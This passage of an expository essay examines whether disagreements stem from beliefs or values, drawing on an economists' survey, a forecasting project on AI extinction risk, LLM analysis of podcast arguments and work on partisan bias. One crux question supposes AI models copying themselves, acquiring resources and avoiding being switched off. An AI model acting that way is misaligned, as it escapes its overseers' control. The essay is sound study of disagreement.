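One proposal was to increase welfare payments to poor families and fund the increase with higher income tax. One values question was whether the government should redistribute more. These are nearly the same question, so unsurprisingly the answers go together. Fuchs and colleagues concede that their values questions could also be called "non-specific" policy preferences.

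The same problem would arise in the town with the flood barrier. If a survey asked Ben whether the town should do more to protect people from floods, his answer would predict his vote very well. But it would not show which of the two Bens he was, because both would say no.

The economists' survey provides a check on how serious this is. Two of the values questions were identical, except that one included an instruction to assume that redistribution caused no loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, average support for redistribution rose by about 12 points out of 100 among labour economists and 16 among public economists. So the ordinary question was partly measuring beliefs about how much redistribution reduces efficiency. Answers to the other version could still depend on other beliefs, such as whether redistribution reduces crime or helps families stay together.

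The objection does not explain everything, though. Values also predicted opinions on union recognition and affirmative action, which are not just forms of redistribution. And the economists' answers about values were only weakly correlated with their estimates, when the correlation should have been strong if those answers merely reflected the estimates. The typical correlation was 0.18 in labour economics and 0.15 in public economics, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Between values and policy opinions it was 0.53 and 0.35. If beliefs did explain the values answers, they must mostly have been beliefs that the questionnaire did not ask about.

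For the petrol tax, the only estimate in the equation was how far people would cut their consumption as the price rose. The equation left out other expectations that might lead an economist to favour the tax, such as that it will reduce pollution or that the government will spend the money well. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that egalitarian economists may have supported the tax because of the programmes it could pay for, a reason that is at least partly a forecast.

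The estimates were also unreliable. The survey asked respondents for a range they were 95 per cent sure contained the true figure, and on a typical labour question 41 per cent of those ranges missed the group's own average. An estimate that is little better than a guess will predict a respondent's opinions poorly, even if their real beliefs strongly influence those opinions.

The survey is therefore evidence against a simple version of Friedman's claim, in which economists disagree about the minimum wage because they disagree about job losses. It is weaker evidence that they would still disagree if they shared all their beliefs.

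### How to score a crux

Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to ask people which questions, if answered, would change their minds. These questions are called *cruxes*. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people with opposing views about AI looked for cruxes together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it worked, and a journal version followed in 2025.

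Comparing cruxes requires a way to score them. The scoring is easiest to see with Ana, who puts the probability of a flood at 0.4, and the version of Ben who doubts there will be a flood and puts it at 0.1. Here are two questions that might matter to them.

| Question | Chance of a yes | Flood forecast after a yes | Flood forecast after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old embankment leaking? | Ana 0.8, Ben 0.2 | Both 0.5 | Both 0 |
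| Will next winter be wet? | Both 0.5 | Ana 0.5, Ben 0.18 | Ana 0.3, Ben 0.02 |

An inspection of the embankment would end the disagreement whatever it found. The weather would change both forecasts but leave them about as far apart as before. The gap would be 0.32 after a wet winter and 0.28 after a dry one, averaging 0.3, the same as the starting gap.

This follows from the laws of probability. If Ana's beliefs are consistent, her forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average out to her present forecast. The same goes for Ben. So they can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts, on average, only if they disagree about the chance of a wet winter.

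Rosenberg and colleagues score these two effects separately. *Value of information* measures how much one person can expect to learn from an answer. *Value of discrimination* measures how much closer together or further apart two people can expect the answer to move them.

Their published examples of value of information match a standard formula from information theory. Write $U$ for the event people are ultimately arguing about and $C$ for a yes to the crux. Then

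$$\text{VOI} = H\big(P(U)\big) - P(C)\,H\big(P(U\mid C)\big) - P(\text{not } C)\,H\big(P(U\mid \text{not } C)\big),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures uncertainty. It is zero when a person is sure either way and greatest when $p$ is one half. The score is therefore the uncertainty someone has now, minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer. Dividing it by $H(P(U))$ gives the score as a share of what they would learn from a crystal ball.

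By this measure, inspecting the embankment would remove 18 per cent of Ana's uncertainty about a flood and 57 per cent of Ben's. Knowing about next winter would remove 3 per cent of hers and 12 per cent of his, but it would not narrow the gap between them.

The logarithms make the score sensitive to changes among very small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted this because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. Value of discrimination also uses a logarithmic scale, so it may not exactly match a gap in percentage points.

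### Two months of argument about extinction

The project brought together 22 people, and its main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 per cent.

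Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a forum and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. They asked everyone how likely the answer to each question was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was.

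One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The forecasts show why it was so little. The median sceptic thought METR had a 1 per cent chance of reaching this conclusion, and would raise their forecast of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it did. The median concerned participant put the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent, and would keep it there if METR reached the conclusion or lower it to about 23 per cent if it didn't. So even if METR reached the conclusion, the two groups would still be about 24 points apart.

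A person who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot coherently expect a better than one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed their present one. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would bring them much closer, or they would already disagree less. Ana and Ben's disagreement about the embankment is an exception, because an inspection could bring them much closer, but in practice they would presumably have had one already.

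The questions that mattered most to sceptics were mostly different from those that mattered most to concerned participants. Sceptics would learn more from progress in lethal technology or from an AI system interfering in an election, while concerned participants would learn more from a solution to aligning AI with human wishes or from a war between major powers. For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's view would not change if prominent alignment researchers became much less worried. A mediator looking for evidence that would move both sides would have to consider who reported it as well as its content.

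Views hardly moved during the project. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant's from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

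The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer time horizon, and much of their disagreement seems to be about how fast AI will change the world. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. Sceptics put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and concerned participants put it at 40. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

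The two groups also had a more basic disagreement about how to reason. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and they started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

The scores are rough. Most of the forecasts took about ten minutes, and nobody forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened at once. The conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as people's views on what a policy would achieve. Someone who doesn't think regulation is harmful might still say that a catastrophe is more likely if the government regulates AI, because governments would probably act only if AI had become alarming.

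The project also provides limited evidence about policy disputes, because participants forecast a catastrophe but did not vote on what to do about one. People may disagree enormously about the forecast and still want the same thing done. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years at 1 per cent, while the median concerned participant put it at 32 per cent. Yet one sceptic thought a 1 per cent chance of such an event called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance. The flood barrier arithmetic allows for this, because if the loss is vast, both forecasts may be well above the threshold for acting.

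### Taking arguments apart with language models

The method of Koçak and colleagues needs only a record of what people have said, which is useful because most people who disagree in public will not spend two months looking for cruxes with their opponents. Their latest version, from September 2026, covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which consists of long interviews, often about AI.

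Language models do nearly all the analysis. They first summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then break the summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and sort each premise into one of the researchers' five types. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, compares keeping an advanced AI under control for ever to building a perpetual motion machine. One of his stated premises is the causal claim that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The models add that nobody has ever managed this with complex software, a fact he left unsaid.

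Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, carry out each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers with the source material and decides on the final version. An ordinary program then checks that the result has the right form. This process produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed and separated the root clashes from those that followed from them.

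Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, disagree on seven points, but only three of these are root disagreements. One is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is causal, about whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones. The third is about whether the way people have coped with past technologies tells us anything about risks that allow no second chance. The models label this one factual, though it could easily be called a forecast. Their disagreement over whether AI is more like a jet engine, which engineers made safer over decades, or a perpetual motion machine is derivative, because it would go away if they agreed about the pace of progress.

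Koçak and colleagues did this for three debates. They compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the arguments, because a debate full of causal claims would produce many causal clashes by chance. The table gives both shares as percentages, with the share of premises in brackets.

| Type | Existential risk | Employment | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
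| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Current fact | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Value | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | see below |

Speakers constantly mention current facts but rarely disagree about them. In debates on existential risk, they disagree about what causes what and what will happen. In debates on employment, nearly half of the root disagreements are about forecasts, many of which concern whether new jobs will replace old ones as they have in the past.

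The debate about AI companionship differs in that more of its clashes are over values than over premises. Eugenia Kuyda says that conversational AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, interviewed separately, does not dispute her measurements, but he thinks human company is worth more and doubts that feeling better because of an artificial partner is the same good. Values account for 33.4 per cent of all clashes in this debate, counting both roots and derivatives, and premises account for 25.6 per cent. Definitions are also over-represented, by 3.7 percentage points.

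Neither excess is statistically significant. The comparison used only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and each one appears in many pairs, so there is much less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests. When the researchers allowed for this by repeatedly redrawing the conclusions at random and recalculating, they found that the excess for values could plausibly lie anywhere from −4.8 to +20.6 points. Even in this comparison, causal beliefs are the largest group of roots.

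Many opponents reached compatible conclusions. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were incompatible, compared with only 26 per cent on companionship. For example, a guest who says that AI friends help lonely people and another who says that they could be used to manipulate children may both be right.

### What people checked, and what a podcast leaves out

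People checked only part of this process. Two doctoral students wrote their own breakdowns of 30 summaries, then read the models' breakdowns of the same summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing made up. But language models had also written the summaries, so the students were not checking the extracted arguments against the interviews.

In the later stages, the models decide which premises clash, what type each clash is and which ones are roots. The evidence that they do this reliably is how often they agree. Two models working separately found the same conflict in 69 to 74 per cent of cases and, when they did, gave it the same type 83 to 87 per cent of the time. This agreement is respectable, but two models can make the same mistake, and the percentages in the table depend on these stages.

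Disagreements about what counts as good evidence also don't fit obviously into any of the five types. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen objects that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions. The models split this objection into a fact about the arguments, a definition of science and a value about how much proof a startling claim needs. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge the gap. It matters because the sceptics and the concerned participants in the forecasting project had this kind of disagreement about evidence.

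Values might also be missing from the results because speakers leave them unsaid. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that the forecasting project, where people had months to make their values explicit, also found that the disagreement was not mainly moral. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because that project asked for the probability of a catastrophe. Different values might bias people's estimates, but they aren't a reason to give different probabilities, so a study that asks only for forecasts will tend to miss disagreements about values.

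One weakness of the first reply is that a model filling a gap in someone's argument may well supply a value everybody accepts, such as that extinction is bad, and miss a disagreement about how much present comfort people should give up to avoid it.

A count of clashes also does not show which one decides the issue. Ana and the Ben on the hill could disagree about a dozen causal questions, from the state of the drains to the barrier's effect on the next street, and about only one value, yet that value might be why they vote differently. The root test checks whether settling one clash would settle another, not whether it would lead the speakers to support the same policy. Many of the conclusions in the podcast are also about how dangerous AI is rather than what anyone should do.

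One host chose the guests, and his interviews lean towards science and technology, so the guests don't represent the public or AI experts. The guests also rarely answer each other, so the method cannot show which disagreements a short conversation would have resolved.

### Why the economists and the AI commentators look different

Some of the contrast comes from the subjects. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, but it has never happened, so people have much more room to disagree about how likely it is than about how bad it would be. Economists have decades of data on the minimum wage, which leaves less room to disagree about its effects than about whether they are good, since the policy openly benefits some people at the expense of others.

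Comparisons within each study support this, because the method stays the same while the subject changes. The economists' values predicted their opinions on the minimum wage but not on school funding. The podcast guests clashed mostly over forecasts when they talked about jobs, but not when they talked about companionship. When the AI debate turns to who gains and who loses, as it did with Sam Altman and Ray Dalio, the disagreement rests partly on values.

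The people differ as well. The economists were specialists with similar training who answered in private. The forecasting project chose its participants because their probabilities were far apart, so their beliefs differed widely from the start. Podcast guests speak to an audience, and may prefer to say that their opponents misunderstand the technology rather than accuse them of caring about the wrong things.

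But the methods alone could have produced much of the contrast. Fuchs and colleagues asked broad questions about values and narrow ones about beliefs, which gave values an advantage as predictors. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for probabilities. Koçak and colleagues analysed conversation, in which people state most of their facts and forecasts but often leave out their values. Each study's method was biased towards the result it found.

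None of these studies applied all three methods to the same dispute. An easier improvement would be to do what the economists did and ask the same question twice, the second time with one belief held fixed. A researcher could ask people on both sides of the AI debate which policies they would support if the chance of a catastrophe were 5 per cent, whatever they think it really is. If their answers converged, their disagreement over policy would probably come from their different forecasts. In the town example, a researcher could ask Ben how he would vote if the chance of a flood were 0.4. Only the version of Ben who doubts the flood would say yes.

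## What if beliefs cannot be separated cleanly from values?

When we ask how Ben would vote if he thought the chance of a flood were 0.4, we assume that his forecast can change while everything else about him stays the same. All the arithmetic about the barrier relies on this assumption. Each resident has one probability and one utility function, and either can change without affecting the other. Real people's beliefs and values may not be so easy to separate.

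### When values shape beliefs

Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue that people tend to see risks in whatever way suits their values, a tendency they call *cultural cognition*. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) used it to explain why the public disagrees so sharply about facts on which most scientists agree. They sorted about 1,500 American adults by how far each favoured hierarchy over equality and individual over collective responsibility. Participants then read about a fictional author with impressive academic credentials. Some read a version in which he warned about climate change, and others read one in which he played down the danger. People were much readier to call him an expert when his conclusion suited their values. The results were similar for nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

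If Kahan and colleagues are right, Ben could sincerely say that he follows the hydrologists, even though his values determine whom he counts as one.

There is another way to read such results. People who trust different sources can move apart while reasoning perfectly well, as Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, point out. Suppose Ana and Ben both start by giving a flood a probability of 0.25, which is odds of 1 to 3. The town's consultants then issue a warning. Bayes' rule says how far each resident should move:

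$$\frac{P(\text{flood}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{no flood}\mid\text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{flood})}{P(\text{no flood})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{flood})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{no flood})}.$$

Ana thinks the consultants are twice as likely to issue a warning if a flood is coming as if it isn't, so her odds double to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4. Ben remembers the bypass and thinks they are three times as likely to issue a warning if no flood is coming as if one is, so his odds fall to 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1. If a second warning arrives and both treat it as fresh evidence, Ana's probability rises to 0.57 and Ben's falls to 0.04. Neither has made an error in reasoning, and their values didn't affect how they updated.

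Kahan's participants may have done something similar. Someone who already thinks that climate change is harmless has some reason to doubt the competence of an author who says otherwise. That doesn't explain why opinions on climate change and handguns go together. Shared values seem to be the reason, but *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) offers an explanation that doesn't need them. In its simulations, agents investigate several unrelated questions and share their evidence, but discount evidence from agents whose beliefs differ from their own. They end up in factions that disagree about every question. Trusting people who share your beliefs is not obviously foolish, because nobody can observe reliability directly, and someone who agrees with you on questions you have studied has a good record as far as you can tell.

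Kahan's own research group accepts that the two explanations are easy to confuse. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Is ideologically motivated reasoning rational?* notes that a motive can determine both what people believe at the start and how they treat new evidence. They then appear to be judging the evidence by their earlier beliefs, when in fact the motive is behind both. (Kahan's thesis also suggests that announcing a scientific consensus should drive people further apart, and his critics say that experiments have mostly failed to find this.)

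*The Fake News Effect* (2020) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. For each of several politically charged quantities, participants gave an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their estimate. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants had to judge which source had sent it. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, each source was, from their point of view, equally likely to send either message. Someone reasoning correctly would therefore learn nothing about the source from the message, whatever their earlier beliefs. But participants trusted messages more when the content favoured their own party.

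This is good evidence that motives distort judgement, because differences in earlier belief or in trust can't explain it. It doesn't show how much of any real dispute comes from motive. The same study argues that motivated people still respond to information, and that sufficiently precise information would make them less polarised.

A system that treats beliefs and values as independent can count the same interest twice. Suppose Ben counts a flood as a loss of 50. He counts building the barrier as a loss of 15, which is the usual 10 plus 5 for losing the field where it would stand. If he didn't own the field, he would put the chance of a flood at 0.25. On that forecast the barrier is worth 12.5 to him, so building it leaves him 2.5 worse off. But owning the field has also lowered his forecast to 0.1. A system that accepts both this forecast and his interest in the field will conclude that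 the barrier leaves him 10 worse off. To avoid this, it would have to estimate what Ben would believe if he didn't own the field, which nobody can observe.

### When a stated belief is a display of loyalty

Some people who give a partisan answer to a factual question don't believe it. Suppose someone can give one of two answers, and enjoys giving the one that flatters their party. Call the value of that enjoyment $g$, call the probability they privately give to the flattering answer $p$, and suppose a researcher pays $m$ for a correct answer. They will give the flattering answer when

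$$pm + g > (1-p)m, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac12 - \frac{g}{2m}.$$

Ordinary surveys pay nothing for accuracy ($m = 0$), so the person gives the flattering answer whatever they believe, and the answer contains no information about $p$. If a correct answer instead earns a dollar, and the enjoyment of giving the flattering answer is worth 20 cents, they give it only when they think it is at least 40 per cent likely to be true.

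Two teams of political scientists tested this idea in 2015. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the two parties' supporters usually answer differently, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half. Also paying a smaller amount for answering "don't know" cut it by about 80 per cent. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna asked about the state of the economy and found that incentives for accuracy removed roughly half of the partisan bias.

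The effect of paying for "don't know" answers suggests that many partisans had no firm view and gave an answer that favored their party, so they were neither reporting a belief nor hiding one.

Paid answers can mislead too. A person who distrusts official statistics might give the official figure to earn the dollar without believing it, and the payment would then hide a real disagreement. The gap that remained could reflect sincere belief, or loyalty too strong for a dollar to overcome. So these experiments show that unpaid answers exaggerate how far partisans differ in their beliefs, but not exactly by how much.

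In the town example, Ben may have said 0.1 to show that he sides with the opponents. If the system stores that number as a forecast, it will try to correct the forecast and fail. It needs to model what Ben gains by saying something as well as what he believes. Paying him for accuracy is difficult, since a forecast about the next twenty years takes twenty years to check. The system could instead pay for accurate answers to questions it can check soon, such as the height of the embankment or next month's river level. If Ana's and Ben's answers converge when they are paid for accuracy, the system has reason to trust their unpaid forecasts less.

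### Same words, different pictures

So far we have assumed that Ana and Ben are disagreeing about the same thing. Oktar and colleagues call a difference in judgement *divergence*. If Ana gives a statement $S$ a probability of 0.4 and Ben gives it 0.1, their divergence is $|P_{\text{Ana}}(S) - P_{\text{Ben}}(S)| = 0.3$. They call a difference in how people represent the subject *misalignment*. Researchers usually measure it by asking each person to rate how similar pairs of items are, then correlating the two sets of ratings. For example, one person might rate gun ownership and gay rights as closely connected while another rates them as unrelated, whatever their opinions on either issue.

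People can be misaligned without diverging. Early astronomers who put the sun at the centre of the universe and those who put the earth there made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Anyone comparing only their predictions would have concluded that they agreed. Both groups could even see the same evidence as support for their view. The stars look the same size all year. Astronomers who thought the earth stood still took this to show that it never moved closer to any star, while the other group thought the stars were so distant that the earth's movement made no visible difference.

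People who seem to hold the same beliefs can still disagree about vaccine mandates. Two people might both believe that vaccines come from scientific research, but disagree about making them compulsory because only one trusts scientists. In a survey with a question about where vaccines come from but none about trust, the two would appear to hold the same beliefs. More data on the benefits of vaccines might not persuade the person who distrusts scientists, and evidence that science is fairly unbiased might have more effect.

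Differences like these may be common. In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Oktar and colleagues describe work by Marti and colleagues on people's concepts of familiar animals and politicians. That work suggested that between 10 and 30 variants of an ordinary concept exist in the population, although people wrongly assume that everyone else means the same thing they do.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found something similar in what people ask of chatbots. They analysed 1,500 short texts from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49 per cent of the texts. No other value appeared in as many as a quarter, and nobody asked for an untruthful model. A system that counted requests would detect no dispute about truthfulness.

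The respondents who explained what they meant by truth had different standards of evidence. Some wanted the facts from all sides so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted expert consensus and reliable sources, or trusted a process such as peer review. Some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, or asked the AI to reject "political correctness" where it got in the way of knowledge. If a minority disputes the view of most experts, an AI that satisfies those who want consensus may look like a censor to those who want unpopular truths.

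Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these standards "potentially incompatible", but it's unclear whether the respondents actually disagreed. Most of those who asked for truthfulness wrote words such as "factual" or "accurate", which don't show which standard they had in mind. The texts averaged 40 words, and two human coders agreed only moderately about which values a text expressed (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some respondents may also have been making separate requests that don't conflict. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to PRISM, sorts preferences about honesty, factual truth, admitting uncertainty and presenting several viewpoints into different clusters, but a person could want all four.

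A system can test whether people have different concepts by asking about specific cases. "Would you call it a flood if the water reached your cellar and stopped there?" would show whether Ana's 0.4 and Ben's 0.1 are forecasts of the same event. A general question such as "Do you care about flooding?" is less useful because nearly everyone in town will say yes. Asking about cases takes more questions, and the system has to guess which cases people will disagree about. Oktar and colleagues suggest that AI methods for finding the examples that best distinguish two people's representations could help, but so far researchers have developed these methods only for simple domains such as face perception.

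### When there is no single number

Ben may not have a probability as exact as 0.1. Suppose he thinks the chance of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.4, and can't be more precise. Decision theorists can represent this with a *set of probabilities*, here every number in that range. If he counts the loss as 50, the barrier is worth anything from 0.1 × 50 = 5 to 0.4 × 50 = 20 to him. Its cost of 10 falls within that range, so his beliefs and values don't determine how he should vote.

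Someone has to add a rule for choosing, and that rule determines how Ben should vote, because reasonable rules conflict. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a cautious person judges each option by its worst expected result under any probability in the set. The barrier costs Ben 10 whatever happens, while going without it could have an expected cost of 20, so he should vote to build. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that a person should keep to the status quo unless a change looks better under every probability in the set. At a probability of 0.1, building has a higher expected cost than not building, so under that rule Ben should vote no. A system that uses the midpoint of 0.25 calculates an expected cost of 12.5 for going without the barrier and recommends building, although Ben never gave 0.25 as his probability.

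The set does show which evidence would help. Ben would have a clear reason to vote yes if a survey narrowed his range to between 0.25 and 0.4, and a clear reason to vote no if it narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.15.

It is harder to establish that Ben's hesitation comes from his beliefs. Suppose he is sure that the probability is 0.25 but can't say how bad a flood would be, and puts the loss anywhere between 20 and 80. The barrier is again worth between 5 and 20 to him, so votes at different prices can't distinguish vague beliefs from vague values, just as they couldn't distinguish the two original Bens. The flood ticket, which pays 10 if the river floods, could help. If Ben is sure of 0.25, he should have a single price for it, 2.5. If his probability is vague, he might buy it for less than 1, sell it for more than 4, and do neither in between. (Many people ask more for something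 they own than they would pay to get it, so a gap between the two prices is only suggestive.)

Incoherent beliefs are a different problem. Suppose Ben says the probability of a flood over the next twenty years is 0.1, and later says it is 0.25 over the next ten. No probability or set of probabilities fits both answers. The barrier is worth at least 12.5 to him if he stands by the 0.25, but only 5 if he stands by the 0.1. The system could show him both answers and ask which he would keep. But if his reply depends on which one he sees first, he may have had no settled belief for the system to find.

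### Reasons that are not numbers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise preference-based alignment, doubt that a utility function can represent even a person's values. A utility function scores every outcome on one scale, so it implies that people can always say which of two outcomes is better or that the two are equally good. Yet someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two or call them equal. They call this a *preferential gap*, and cite experiments in which people have such gaps.

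A gap is different from indifference. If Ben were indifferent about the barrier, a one-pound discount would win his vote. If he still can't decide after the discount, he isn't indifferent, and a system that recorded him as indifferent would wrongly predict that a small discount would win his vote.

Their deeper objection is that numbers leave out reasons. Many concepts people reason with both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these *thick* concepts. If Ben says the levy for the barrier is unfair, he is partly describing who pays and who benefits, and partly condemning the levy. The five-way sorting of premises would have to split his remark into a fact and a value, and he might reject the result. He might also apply "unfair" to a new plan in ways that neither part would predict.

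Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options by several separate standards, such as safety, fairness and the view of the river. They then *commensurate*, weighing the standards against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally they *decide*, using the resulting ranking. This model of Ben would include his reason for opposing the barrier, which is the levy, so a system using it could predict that he would accept the same barrier if it were paid for differently. The system couldn't predict that from a single utility figure for the barrier and levy together.

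Defenders of expected utility can reply that a utility function may take fairness as one of its inputs, and so already represent much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see considerable merit in this reply, but object that the function would still put every option on one scale, and that judging fairness or helpfulness is too complicated to treat as reading off a feature. They also grant that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, and say that a practical alternative should be compact too. The case against expected utility as a complete account of human reasons seems strong, but their three-stage alternative is still a proposal, with no experiment showing that a system using it would understand people better.

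### What a system could store

One way to keep people's reasons is to keep their own words. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how much different kinds of statement reveal, again using PRISM. The 1,396 participants studied had scored the importance of seven qualities in an AI's replies, such as being factual or safe, and had then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. People who gave a quality a high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on text measures designed to match it.

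Written comments were more informative about at least one feature, the length of a reply. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. The importance scores did not predict these differences. But personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants liked in general improved them by 1.11. Most people had only about six conversations, so there was little data to learn from.

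Another option is a map of premises, which language models can extract from arguments. The map would label each premise by type and link it to the conclusions it supports. It would show a system that Ben's forecast depends on his distrust of the consultants, but not how much he would change his mind if he stopped distrusting them.

A system may need several representations because no single one does everything. Comparing plans requires numbers, but nobody can recover Ben's words from a stored probability. It would be safer to keep what he said, work out numbers when they are needed for a decision, and let him check the result.

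| Representation | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One probability and one utility function | Enough to calculate what each plan is worth to Ben and predict his vote | His doubts, his reasons, what he means by "flood", and any influence of his values on his forecast |
| A set of probabilities | How unsure he is, and which evidence would settle his choice | A definite recommendation, unless someone adds a rule for choosing; his reasons; any incoherence |
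| A causal map of typed premises | What his conclusion rests on, and whether to check, clarify or bargain | How strongly he holds each premise; thick concepts, which fit no single label; whether he was sincere |
| Free text | His own words, with their conditions and concrete requests | Direct calculation and easy comparison with Ana; whatever he left unsaid |

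## Can dialogue narrow a disagreement once its source is known?

Suppose a mediator has established that Ben votes against the barrier because he puts the chance of a flood at 0.1, while Ana puts it at 0.4. The obvious next step is to have them talk. In theory, this must narrow their disagreement if they start from the same assumptions, reason perfectly and trust each other. Experiments with people give more mixed results, and the outcome seems to depend heavily on which belief they discuss.

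### When honest people have to agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can reach common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities, without revealing their evidence.

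To prove this, suppose Ana's 0.4 is common knowledge. Then she would have given the same number whichever of the publicly possible pieces of evidence she had seen. So someone with her prior who knew only the public information would also say 0.4. The same reasoning applies to Ben's number, and since he has the same prior, it must be 0.4 too.

Aumann's example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

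Agreement can take longer. Suppose there are nine equally likely ways the next twenty years could go, numbered 1 to 9, and the town floods only in numbers 3 and 4. Ana can tell from her evidence whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben can tell from his whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows what kind of evidence the other has. The true number is 1.

| Speaker | Chance of a flood | What the listener can infer |
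|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | The number is not 7, 8 or 9, which Ben knew |
| Ben | 1/2 | The number is in 1–4, which Ana knew |
| Ana | 1/3 | The number is not 4, or Ana would now be certain of a flood |
| Ben | 1/3 | Nothing new |

Ben changes his mind when Ana gives the same number a second time. In the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. They also showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any given number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

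People who exchange only their forecasts may agree on a poor one. Suppose Ana has inspected the north sluice gate and Ben the south, each gate is equally likely to be open or shut, and the town floods if exactly one is open. Both put the chance of a flood at 1/2, so they agree and learn nothing. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known for certain whether the town would flood. A mediator should therefore get people to exchange their evidence as well as their forecasts.

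Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked whether the conversation might take absurdly long, and expected that it would. He found instead that two people with a common prior can get within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of messages of order

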